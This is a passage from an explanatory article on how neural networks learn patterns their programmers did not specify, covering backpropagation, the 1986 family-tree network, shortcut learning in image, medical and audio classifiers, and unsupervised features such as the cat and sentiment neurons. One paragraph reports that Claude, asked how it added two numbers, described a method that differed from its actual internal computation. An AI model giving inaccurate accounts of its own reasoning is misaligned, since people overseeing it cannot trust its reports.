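# How neural networks learn patterns that their programmers cannot identify

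## What is programmed and what is learned

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called parameters, or weights, which nobody sets by hand. Programmers write a training procedure, which runs the network on many examples and adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the target outputs. Any regularity in the examples that helps with this can end up in the parameters, even if nobody had thought of it. A regularity that the network detects and uses is usually called a learned pattern or feature.

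Most image recognition, translation and chatbots now rely on networks of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data, and describes their inner workings as "poorly understood". The people who build these systems know how they trained the network, but not necessarily what it learned. The arithmetic of training shows where these two kinds of knowledge differ.

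### Neurons, parameters and one step of training

The basic component is the neuron, or unit. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. In the notation of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the total input to unit $j$ is

$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji}$$

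where $y_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$. Their fixed function, $y_j = 1/(1+e^{-x_j})$, squashes any total into the range from 0 to 1. A unit can also have a bias, which is just one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1.

Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because the task specifies what should go in and what should come out, but not what the units in between should do. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is a representation of that input.

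Training needs a measure of how bad the outputs are, called the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between output and target, summed over all outputs and all examples. Gradient descent calculates, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a single neuron has inputs 1 and 0.5 and weights 0.2 and −0.4. The total is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, which the function turns into an output of 0.5. If the target is 1, the loss is ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. The slope of the loss for each weight is the product of the error (−0.5), the steepness of the function at this point (0.25) and the input that the weight multiplies. The slope is therefore −0.125 for the first weight and −0.0625 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers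 the loss. With a step size of 1, the weights move to 0.325 and −0.3375. On the same inputs, the neuron's output is now about 0.539 and the loss is about 0.106.

Refinements aside, training repeats this step many times, adjusting all the parameters at once. But a hidden unit has no target, so it has no error of its own. Backpropagation, the method in the 1986 paper, gets around this with the chain rule from calculus. To find the slope for a hidden unit's output, it takes each unit that the hidden unit feeds, multiplies that unit's slope by the connecting weight, and adds up the results. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Training therefore adjusts each hidden unit towards whatever helps the layers above it produce the right answer. This calculation, rather than a person, determines when a hidden unit should be active, and Rumelhart and colleagues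 pointed out that determining this amounts to determining what the unit represents.

### What the programmers choose

Programmers choose the architecture (the number of layers, their width and how they connect), the data, the loss, the step size and how long to train. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), for example, lists the full configuration of a small language model in one short table: eight layers, each 1,024 numbers wide; a step size of 0.0003; 50,000 steps; and about 1.64 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. No entry in the table concerns grammar, geography or anything else the text might be about.

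These choices fix the number of parameters but not their values, which typically start out random. In *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), a few settings, including six layers, a width of 1,024 and eight parallel sub-networks per layer, produce a model with 330,567,680 parameters. That is small by current standards. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 16 billion.

### Where the targets come from

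Researchers sort training into three regimes according to the source of the targets.

Supervised training uses examples that each carry a target answer, called a label. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) illustrates this with a collection of images, each marked "cat" or "non-cat".

Unsupervised training uses no labels supplied by people. It includes self-supervised training, which creates the target from the data, for example by hiding the next word of a sentence and scoring the network's prediction.

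Semi-supervised training combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In a common version, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls self-training, a model trained on the labelled examples assigns labels to the rest, and these pseudo-labels then serve as training targets.

Rothschild counts next-word prediction as supervised learning with automatic labels, because the mechanism is the same, while Lao (2026), in *Position*, treats self-supervised methods as unsupervised, because no person annotated the data. This disagreement is about terminology, since the gradient-descent step described above is the same in all three regimes. Lao's more substantive point is that unlabelled data still reflects people's choices. Photographers centre their subjects, and an ordinary web image search for "cup" returns many cups with the handle on the right. A network trained on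 such pictures can learn these patterns, even though the programmer who collected the pictures never chose them and may never have noticed them.

In every training regime, the aim is to do well on new inputs, but a network with enough parameters can do well on inputs it has already seen by memorising them. Programmers therefore train the network on one part of the data, the training data, and measure its performance on another part, the test data, which they did not use to set the parameters. A good test score is evidence that the network has learned something that carries over to new examples from the same source, but programmers cannot tell from the score what it has learned.

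### The family-tree network

One experiment in the 1986 paper uses two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same shape. The researchers wrote the trees as triples of person, relationship and person, such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer). The network receives the first two terms and has to produce the third.

The network has 24 input units for the first person, one for each individual, and 12 for the relationship, one each for father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. A question switches on one unit in each group. The inputs therefore contain no hint of who resembles whom. Colin's input is no more like his sister Charlotte's than like an Italian grandfather's. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, a companion paper on the same network, explains that this was deliberate, to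 remove any cue that might suggest the right features. The person units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both groups of hidden units feed a layer of 12, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, again one per person. These connections have 576 weights in total, not counting biases.

Both 1986 papers give the number of triples as 104, while *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) counts 112 in the same data. Both figures are correct. The trees contain 56 facts per family, or 112 in total. But the two children in the youngest generation each have two aunts and two uncles, and the 1986 network answers a question about a child's aunts or uncles by switching on two output units together. Counting questions instead of facts gives 52 per family, or 104 in total.

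The researchers trained the network on 100 of the 104 family relationships in 1,500 sweeps, starting from random weights between −0.3 and +0.3. Neither the inputs nor the targets included anyone's nationality, generation or branch of the family. After training, the researchers drew a diagram of the weights from the input units representing people to the six hidden units. Unit 1 mainly separated English people from Italian people. Unit 2 tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and Unit 6 tracked the branch of the family.

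A unit can come to track generation even though generation appears nowhere in the data. Only six units represent the 24 people, so the people have to share units. Because the starting weights are random, one unit may happen to be slightly more active for some of the grandparents. A unit in a later layer can then use that activity to infer that if the first person is in the grandparents' generation and the relationship is has-husband, the answer is in that generation too. Hinton calls such a step a micro-inference. It helps with several questions at once, so the slopes from those questions point the same way and add up over a sweep. When an adjustment helps with one question but hurts another, the slopes partly cancel. The researchers also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, which gradually reduced the weights that were not lowering the loss.

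None of the network's six person units encoded sex. This surprised Hinton at first, since sex looks like the most obvious fact about a family member. His probable explanation is that each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman, whoever's aunt she is), so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six relationship units did nothing but predict the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that there would have been more pressure to encode the first person's sex if the list had included a word like "spouse". Someone choosing the useful features in advance would quite likely have included the first person's sex.

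The experiment is a weak test of generalisation because it held out only four triples. The Nature paper reports correct answers on all four; the companion paper describes two runs from different random starts, one with four right and one with three. Two details make the result more persuasive than the score alone does. In training, the first person in each test question had never appeared together with the correct answer, so a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have tended to avoid that answer. In all four cases, the network also slightly activated the matching person in the other family, as one would expect if the two families share most of their representation.

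### The same task as an ordinary program

A programmer could solve the family-tree problem in an afternoon without any learning. One line of code would define an aunt as a parent's sister or the wife of a parent's brother. If the program named the wrong aunt, the programmer could step through the code, find that line and correct it. Large conventional programs do surprise their programmers, and finding the faulty line can take weeks, but the fault is still in a line that somebody wrote.

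The trained network also runs on code, and none of that code is about aunts. Much the same code would produce a network about chemistry if it were given a table of chemical reactions instead of the family trees. The network's handling of aunts is spread over its 576 weights. Anyone can print out the weights, but the printout doesn't show what they do together.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, draws the same contrast by comparing generative AI with a video game. A video game character speaks a line of dialogue because a person programmed it. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, writes that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the system's mechanisms emerge from these choices.

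### Three senses of "unidentified"

People who say that a network has learned patterns its programmers cannot identify may mean any of three things, and they can easily confuse a weak claim with a strong one.

The weakest is that the pattern was *unspecified*, meaning that nobody wrote it down beforehand. This is true of nearly everything a network learns, and the pattern need not be mysterious. Generation in the family trees was unspecified, but the researchers recognised it as soon as they plotted the weights. Even when people know which regularity they want the network to detect, the method for detecting it can be unspecified. In another experiment in the 1986 paper, the network had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. Rumelhart and colleagues supplied the right answers but no method. Training gave each of two hidden units weights in the ratio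 1:2:4 on each side of the midpoint, with opposite signs across it, so that only a symmetrical row cancels to zero.

A pattern is *unread* if nobody has yet found it in the trained network. In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, encountered one in a network that steered a Humvee. The network drove well until it came to a bridge and swerved. As Davide Castelvecchi recounted in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), Pomerleau had to test the network's responses to many images before he found that it had been steering by the grass at the roadside, a kind of pattern now called a shortcut. Grass is easy to see, but the pattern was unread until then because nobody knew the network was using it.

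With effort and the right tools, researchers can identify patterns in a network that no one had recognized before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its Claude model adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. No one designed this method, and Anthropic's researchers found it only by examining the model's internal activity. When they asked Claude how it had done the sum, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Most of what large models do is still unexplained. The 1986 network was readable partly because its makers added the 0.2% shrinkage to make the weights easier to interpret. There is no such diagram for a model with 16 billion parameters, and networks may also store several features in overlapping sets of neurons.

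The strongest claim is that the pattern is *imperceptible*, meaning that people cannot perceive it in the data even when told it is there. The computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi gave Scientific American the hypothetical case of a network that learns from old mammograms to recognise markers of future cancer that no doctor knows about. The example does not specify whether radiologists could learn to spot these markers once someone pointed them out. If they could, the markers were only unread, not imperceptible.

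Researchers can sometimes measure a pattern that nobody can see. A programmer can even plant a faint regularity in a set of images on purpose, know precisely what it is, and still be unable to tell by eye which images contain it.

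## Supervised training: learning from labels

A label specifies what the network should output for a photograph of a horse, but not which part of the photograph should lead to that output. Minimising the loss favours any feature of the photograph that predicts the label.

### What the loss rewards

Networks that sort inputs into classes usually train on the cross-entropy loss instead of the squared error used in the 1986 experiments. The network converts its output scores into a probability for each class, and the loss on an example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

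Take the simplest case, with two classes. Write the label $y$ as +1 or −1, and let the score be a weighted sum of cues in the input, $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where each cue $x_i$ is also +1 or −1. The probability of the correct label is $p = 1/(1+e^{-yf})$, and the slope of the loss for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -(1-p)\, y\, x_i$$

The product $y x_i$ is +1 when the cue agrees with the label and −1 when it disagrees. The factor $1-p$ is the error that remains on that example. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight a little on every example where the cue and label agree and lowers it where they disagree. The examples the network still gets wrong change the weight the most.

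If all the weights start at zero, $p$ is ½ everywhere, and a cue that agrees with the label a fraction $q$ of the time has an average slope of $-(q - ½)$. If a cue agrees half the time, this slope is zero, so on average its weight is not pushed in either direction. A cue that usually disagrees gets a negative weight, which makes it as useful as one that usually agrees.

The formula contains the cue's value, the label and the remaining error. It has no term for whether the cue is a horse's head or a line of text in the corner of the picture. In a deep network, the cues feeding the last layer are the outputs of hidden units. Backpropagation uses the same error to adjust the weights that compute these outputs, so training also builds detectors for predictive cues that nobody listed.

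### A shortcut that beats the intended cue

Suppose the designer has in mind a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the data also contain a second cue that agrees 95% of the time. Given the label, the cues err independently, and the two labels are equally common. If both weights start at zero, the initial slopes of the loss with respect to them are −0.40 and −0.45, so the second cue has the larger weight from the first step.

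Training then moves the weights toward the values that give the lowest average loss. Here those values are the log-odds of each cue being right: ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20 for the intended cue and ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 for the second. In 1,000 examples, the cues agree about 860 times. In the remaining 140 they point to different labels, and the classifier always follows the second cue because its weight is larger. The second cue is correct in 95 of those 140 and the intended cue in only 45, so the best possible classifier always gives the second cue's answer, and it scores 95% in testing.

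In a setting where the second cue is random, the classifier still gives that cue's answer every time, so it scores 50%. A classifier that used only the intended cue would score 90% in both settings. The extra errors occur only when the second cue is present and wrong. If that cue were missing (a value of 0), the intended cue would decide every case and the score would be 90%, so blanking out a suspect cue can make a classifier look safer than it is.

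Nothing in training discourages the classifier from using the other cue as well, since the lowest average loss is 0.325 with the intended cue alone and 0.119 with both. The test score can't show which cues the classifier learned, because one that ignored the intended cue entirely would also get 95%.

The second cue is a shortcut, like the roadside grass that Pomerleau's Humvee steered by. The usual definition of shortcut learning comes from Robert Geirhos and colleagues. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* summarises it as a deep network's tendency to settle on rules that score well on a benchmark (a standard test set) but fail when conditions differ.

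### Why simple cues come first

In the example above, the network relies on the shortcut because it is the better predictor. A network can also rely on a shortcut that predicts less well, if that shortcut is easier to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small network on an artificial task.

Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is always +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero.

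The XOR rule is hard to start learning because each of its two inputs, taken alone, agrees with the label exactly half the time, so the average slopes described above are zero. A neuron makes progress only if its random starting weights already combine the two inputs slightly in the right way, and its progress is proportional to that small head start. The shortcut predicts the label by itself, so its weight gets a steady push from the beginning as well as growing in proportion to its size. The XOR weights and the shortcut's weight both grow like compound interest, but the steady push behind the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, or 100 when there are 10,000 inputs (leaving aside logarithmic factors).

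The factor $1-p$ keeps the late XOR weights from catching up. Once the network answers confidently from the shortcut, $p$ is close to 1 on almost every example, so little error remains to learn from. The exceptions still produce large errors, but they are too rare to compensate. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as the shortcut's contribution to the score increases. As *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and to 0% on the exceptions, even with roughly enough data to learn XOR without the shortcut.

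The proof assumes a nearly perfect shortcut, with λ much smaller than 1/log *d*, so that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. It also assumes small starting weights, small steps, enough neurons and a large batch of fresh examples at every step. If λ stays fixed, the theorem does not apply and the network can do better. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several neurons learned the XOR rule around step 500, and the network eventually classified the exceptions correctly too. The neurons that detected the shortcut remained after others had learned the XOR rule.

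LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised version with one neuron. Before the model learns XOR, the shortcut's contribution to the score settles at ln((1−λ)/λ), which for λ = 5% is the ln 19 of the earlier example. The XOR weight then grows at a rate of 2λ(1−λ) ln((1−λ)/λ). This rate is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the model can take three times as long to learn the real rule from a dataset that looks cleaner.

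Real images are far messier than strings of +1 and −1, and nobody has proved anything comparable for a large network. But the two conditions, a cue that is useful on its own and an error that shrinks to nothing, are not unique to XOR.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

In the best-known case, an image classifier learned to recognise horses partly by a tag naming the photograph's source. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores. For each decision, the researchers computed an attribution map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the output. One classifier's maps for horses centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. Cutting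 out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" answer, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

Retellings often omit that this classifier used Fisher vectors, an older statistical technique, rather than a neural network. A neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs responded to the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it. But the network had a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers' software padded the edges. The padding was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs, and the network had learned to use this padding to recognise aeroplanes. Researchers had looked through its attribution maps for all 20 classes without noticing, and found the pattern only when a program grouped similar maps together.

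Anyone can see a source tag or a blue border, but these patterns remained unread, in the previous section's sense, because people rarely look through 9,963 photographs one by one.

The stakes are higher with medical images. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks on similar data. Their negative examples came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, and their positive examples came from 408 images that others had gathered from publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

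The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because those images came from one region and one research team. Those networks also did badly on outside data. Two simpler models did no better, so the size of the network did not cause the problem.

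To find out what the networks were using, the researchers edited the images. X-rays carry a small marker showing which side is left or right, and its style differed between the collections. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that these changes were far larger than chance would produce. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

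The networks did detect some signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs as well as altering the markers. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

Better data collection helps, up to a point. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, tested several COVID-19 image collections for differences in sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, a popular set assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three sets curated by medical professionals. Such tests can detect only the differences they measure, however. *Mask of Truth*, from 2025, covered different parts of medical images and compared the networks' scores. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in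 glaucoma detection, although other analyses still pointed to a problem there. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists further cases, including networks that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, chose a task where, unlike in the COVID-19 study, there should have been nothing real to find. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that they used more than 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites to train a standard image network, ResNet18, to predict which patients said they avoided beer. They trained a second network to do the same for refried beans.

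The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen avoider than to a randomly chosen non-avoider, so guessing would give 0.5. The results are modest, but with this many X-rays Hill and colleagues could rule out luck.

An earlier experiment by the same group suggests how this can happen. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the same collection of X-rays to identify the clinic that took each image, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed between clinics. If eating and drinking habits differ too, a network that detects a clinic's equipment or markings can predict beer drinking better than chance without any information about beer.

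The researchers tried to remove such cues, with little success. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a network that could no longer use one cue would learn another that it had not used before. It could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. This fits the gradient formula, because removing a cue restores the error that the cue had eliminated, and training then strengthens the network's use of the next-best predictor.

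### The tank story

Many introductions to the subject use a different example, in which a network is trained to detect camouflaged tanks. In the version in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of trees, trained a network on half of each, and found that it classified all the others correctly. The Pentagon then reported that in its own tests the network did no better than chance. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

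This probably never happened. Nobody has traced the story to a documented experiment, and the written versions, which go back to at least 1992, contradict one another. In one version, told by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, the difference lay in how two rolls of film had been developed. The most likely origin is a conference in Los Angeles in the 1960s. About half a century later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk there on a network that detected tanks, and standing up to suggest that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Even if he remembered this accurately, nobody is known to have checked whether his suggestion was right.

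### Searching for shortcuts automatically

In most of these cases, someone had to suspect a particular cue or notice something odd in a picture. Two methods from 2026 automate part of the search for such cues.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, mainly those that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label. To test whether the classifier relies on a pattern, the researchers have another language model rewrite examples to remove it while preserving the meaning, then measure whether the classifier's answer changes.

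BERT, an older language model, used nine of ten patterns that survived the filter, and its successor RoBERTa used six. The patterns included negation in the second sentence, which goes with the label "contradiction", and heavy word overlap between the sentences, which goes with "follows". One of the strongest statistical patterns paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Neither network relied on it, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten.

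Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on two sets of film reviews, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They could test five patterns in one set and eight in the other, and BERT used none of them. Removing a pattern changed its probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. The patterns were words of praise or complaint, which predict the label because they express the reviewer's opinion. When the rewritten review expressed the same opinion in other words, BERT's answer stayed the same. They trained the model only once on each set. The method also cannot find a shortcut that no short program can express, such as a writing style.

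In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained networks to recognise five sounds and planted shortcuts in the training data. In each experiment, every training clip of one target sound also contained a companion sound that the other classes lacked. They then tested each network on target clips with and without the companion. To name the cue a network used, their method silences short stretches of a clip to find those that matter most to the answer, has six audio models describe what remains, and keeps descriptions on which at least three agree. Each score below is the mean of the network's accuracy on the target sound and its accuracy on everything else, so guessing would give 0.5.

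| Target sound | Companion sound | Score with companion | Score without | Cue that the method named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None related to clocks |

The dog network did not learn the shortcut, although a clock accompanied every dog in its training clips. Bolaños and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps barking is so easy to detect that it left little error for the clock to reduce, or perhaps the clocks were too faint. A network may not use a cue that predicts the label, so researchers have to test each network to find out whether it does.

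### Is a shortcut really a mistake?

One can object to calling these patterns shortcuts, because the network did what the loss rewarded. The source tag did predict horses in those photographs, and in the 90/95 example the classifier that followed the shortcut was the best one possible. On this view, a "shortcut" is just a pattern the designer did not want, and the fault lies in the data or in the designer's expectations. Hill makes a related point in Dartmouth Health's account, that saying the model is cheating treats it like a person.

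Part of the answer is that a definition can do without anyone's wishes. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides, and in use it adds none:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \text{core}, \text{spurious}) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \text{core})$$

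$$P_{\text{use}}(y \mid \text{core}, \text{spurious}) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid \text{core})$$

In the 90/95 example, when the intended cue is "yes", the label has a 90% chance of being "yes". During training, if the shortcut is also "yes", the chance rises to 99.4%. Once the shortcut is random, its value no longer affects the chance, which stays at 90%. A classifier that still relies on the shortcut then gives wrong answers, as judged by its own labels.

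Tanaka and colleagues' model predicts which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without changing their order changes neither the algorithms' behaviour nor the correct prediction. The researchers confirmed this by rerunning the algorithms on stretched versions of the test functions. On these versions, the model's R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to information that stretching does not affect scored 0.45 on both the original and stretched functions.

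The objection still has some force, because somebody has to say where the system will be used. In network security, for example, a classifier can often use the time stamps in encrypted traffic to identify which app produced it. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searches 19 traffic datasets for such fields. It ranks the fields by how strongly they are associated with the label, but deciding which top-ranked fields are shortcuts requires knowledge of how the network protocols work.

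A network's purpose can matter even when a cue is reliable everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, including at new hospitals. If one sex tested positive more often everywhere, a COVID-19 network could use sex as a cue and keep part of its score at every hospital. Sex would then not be spurious under Tanaka and colleagues' definition. A doctor would still have reason to object, because the patient's sex is already in the records and the X-ray was taken to examine the lungs.

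## Unsupervised training: learning without labels

In unsupervised training, a network's task may be to rebuild its input, to match it with an altered copy, or to predict what comes next in a sequence. Programmers usually set such a task to get the representation that the network builds while learning it, which they can then use in other systems. The representation includes a feature if that feature lowers the loss on the training task, which may have little to do with the network's later use.

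### Four training tasks

An autoencoder turns an input into a representation and then rebuilds the input from it. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used this loss in each stage of their network, shown here for one image $x$:

$$L = \lVert W_2 W_1^{T} x - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j (W_1^{T} x)^2}$$

The weights $W_1$ turn the pixels into a representation, and the weights $W_2$ turn it back into pixels. The first term adds up the squared errors across all pixels. The second is a penalty that grows as more groups of units become active, where $H_j$ defines group $j$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This penalty pushes the network to describe each image with few groups. The loss favours patterns that account for many pixels in many images. At equal contrast, a detail that covers 100 of an image's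 40,000 pixels contributes only about 0.25% of the error, even if it matters a lot to a person.

Contrastive learning starts with two altered copies of each image. SimCLR, a widely used version, crops the picture at random, shifts its colours and blurs it. The loss for a copy $a$ is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s(a,a')/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(a,k)/\tau}}$$

where $a'$ is the other copy of the same image, $s$ measures how similar two representations are, and $k$ runs over $a'$ and the copies of other images. The constant $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the matching copy as the correct answer. It favours features that survive the alterations and differ from one image to the next. Because the colours shift, exact colour is a poor clue, and the network can discard it at little cost. Whoever chooses the alterations is also choosing what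 the network may ignore.

Next-word prediction uses cross-entropy too, summed over the positions in a text:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a product review reads "It broke within a week and I am very", and the next word is "disappointed". A network that doesn't track the reviewer's mood might give that word a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0, while one that does might give it 0.3, for a loss of 1.2. Gradient descent therefore favours a feature for mood, even though nobody has labelled any review as happy or unhappy.

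Anomaly detection looks for inputs unlike the normal ones, such as a cracked bottle on a production line. A distance-based detector stores $N$ normal images $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and gives a new image $x$ the score

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2} \right)$$

This is a soft version of the squared distance to the nearest stored image, and a larger $\gamma$ gives the nearest images more influence. Every pixel counts equally in the distance, whether it belongs to a crack or to the picture's grain. The basic detector has no weights to train, so it isn't a neural network, but other detectors apply the same idea to a network's representations.

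### The cat neuron and the sentiment neuron

Le and colleagues trained their billion-weight autoencoder on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines. Afterwards they showed the network 37,000 labelled test images, of which 13,026 were faces, and checked how well each neuron separated faces from everything else. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time.

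Picking the neuron with the highest test score inflates the result, but not by much here, since the best neuron in the same network before training scored only 67.0%. When the researchers retrained the network without the frames in which a face-detection program had found a face, the best neuron's score dropped to 72.5%. The detector evidently formed because faces were common in the videos.

A similar test with cat faces identified the neuron that made the experiment famous. It classified 74.8% of the test images correctly, again compared with 64.8% for always answering "no". The name "cat neuron" overstates its accuracy, but nobody had trained the network to respond to cats.

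In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly one character) of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's representations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights towards zero. One unit stood out among those that still had substantial weight. It classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy on its own, while all 4,096 units together reached 92.88%.

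Radford and colleagues also had the network generate reviews while they held the sentiment unit at a fixed value. At +1 the reviews were positive, and at −1 they were mostly negative, with some positive sentences mixed in. The unit therefore affected which words the network produced. The researchers called it an open question why sentiment had ended up in a single unit. Sentiment probably helps to predict the text of a review, and this type of network updates each unit separately, which may make features more likely to occupy one unit.

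Later language models can spread information about sentiment across more neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found a sentiment direction, a particular weighted combination of internal numbers, in the small version of GPT-2. Many neurons contribute to this direction, including one that responds to words like "however" when they follow something negative.

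Le's and Radford's teams both used labelled examples of faces, cats and film reviews to identify these features. This method would have missed any neuron that responded to something for which nobody had a labelled test set.

### X-rays, trucks and fish

Unsupervised training can also produce shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for them in several widely used image models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). The titles refer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner.

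Their medical example uses PubMedCLIP, a version of the model CLIP that was trained further on radiology images and their captions. CLIP learned by a variant of contrastive learning that matches each image from the internet with its caption instead of with a second copy of the image. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Most of the negative X-rays came from a single hospital, while all the positives and the remaining negatives came from a mixed collection on the website GitHub.

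The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, was 88.6%. It classified every X-ray from the hospital correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it gave a positive result for 40% of the images from patients without COVID-19. That rate is a rough estimate because the test set contained only 25 such images.

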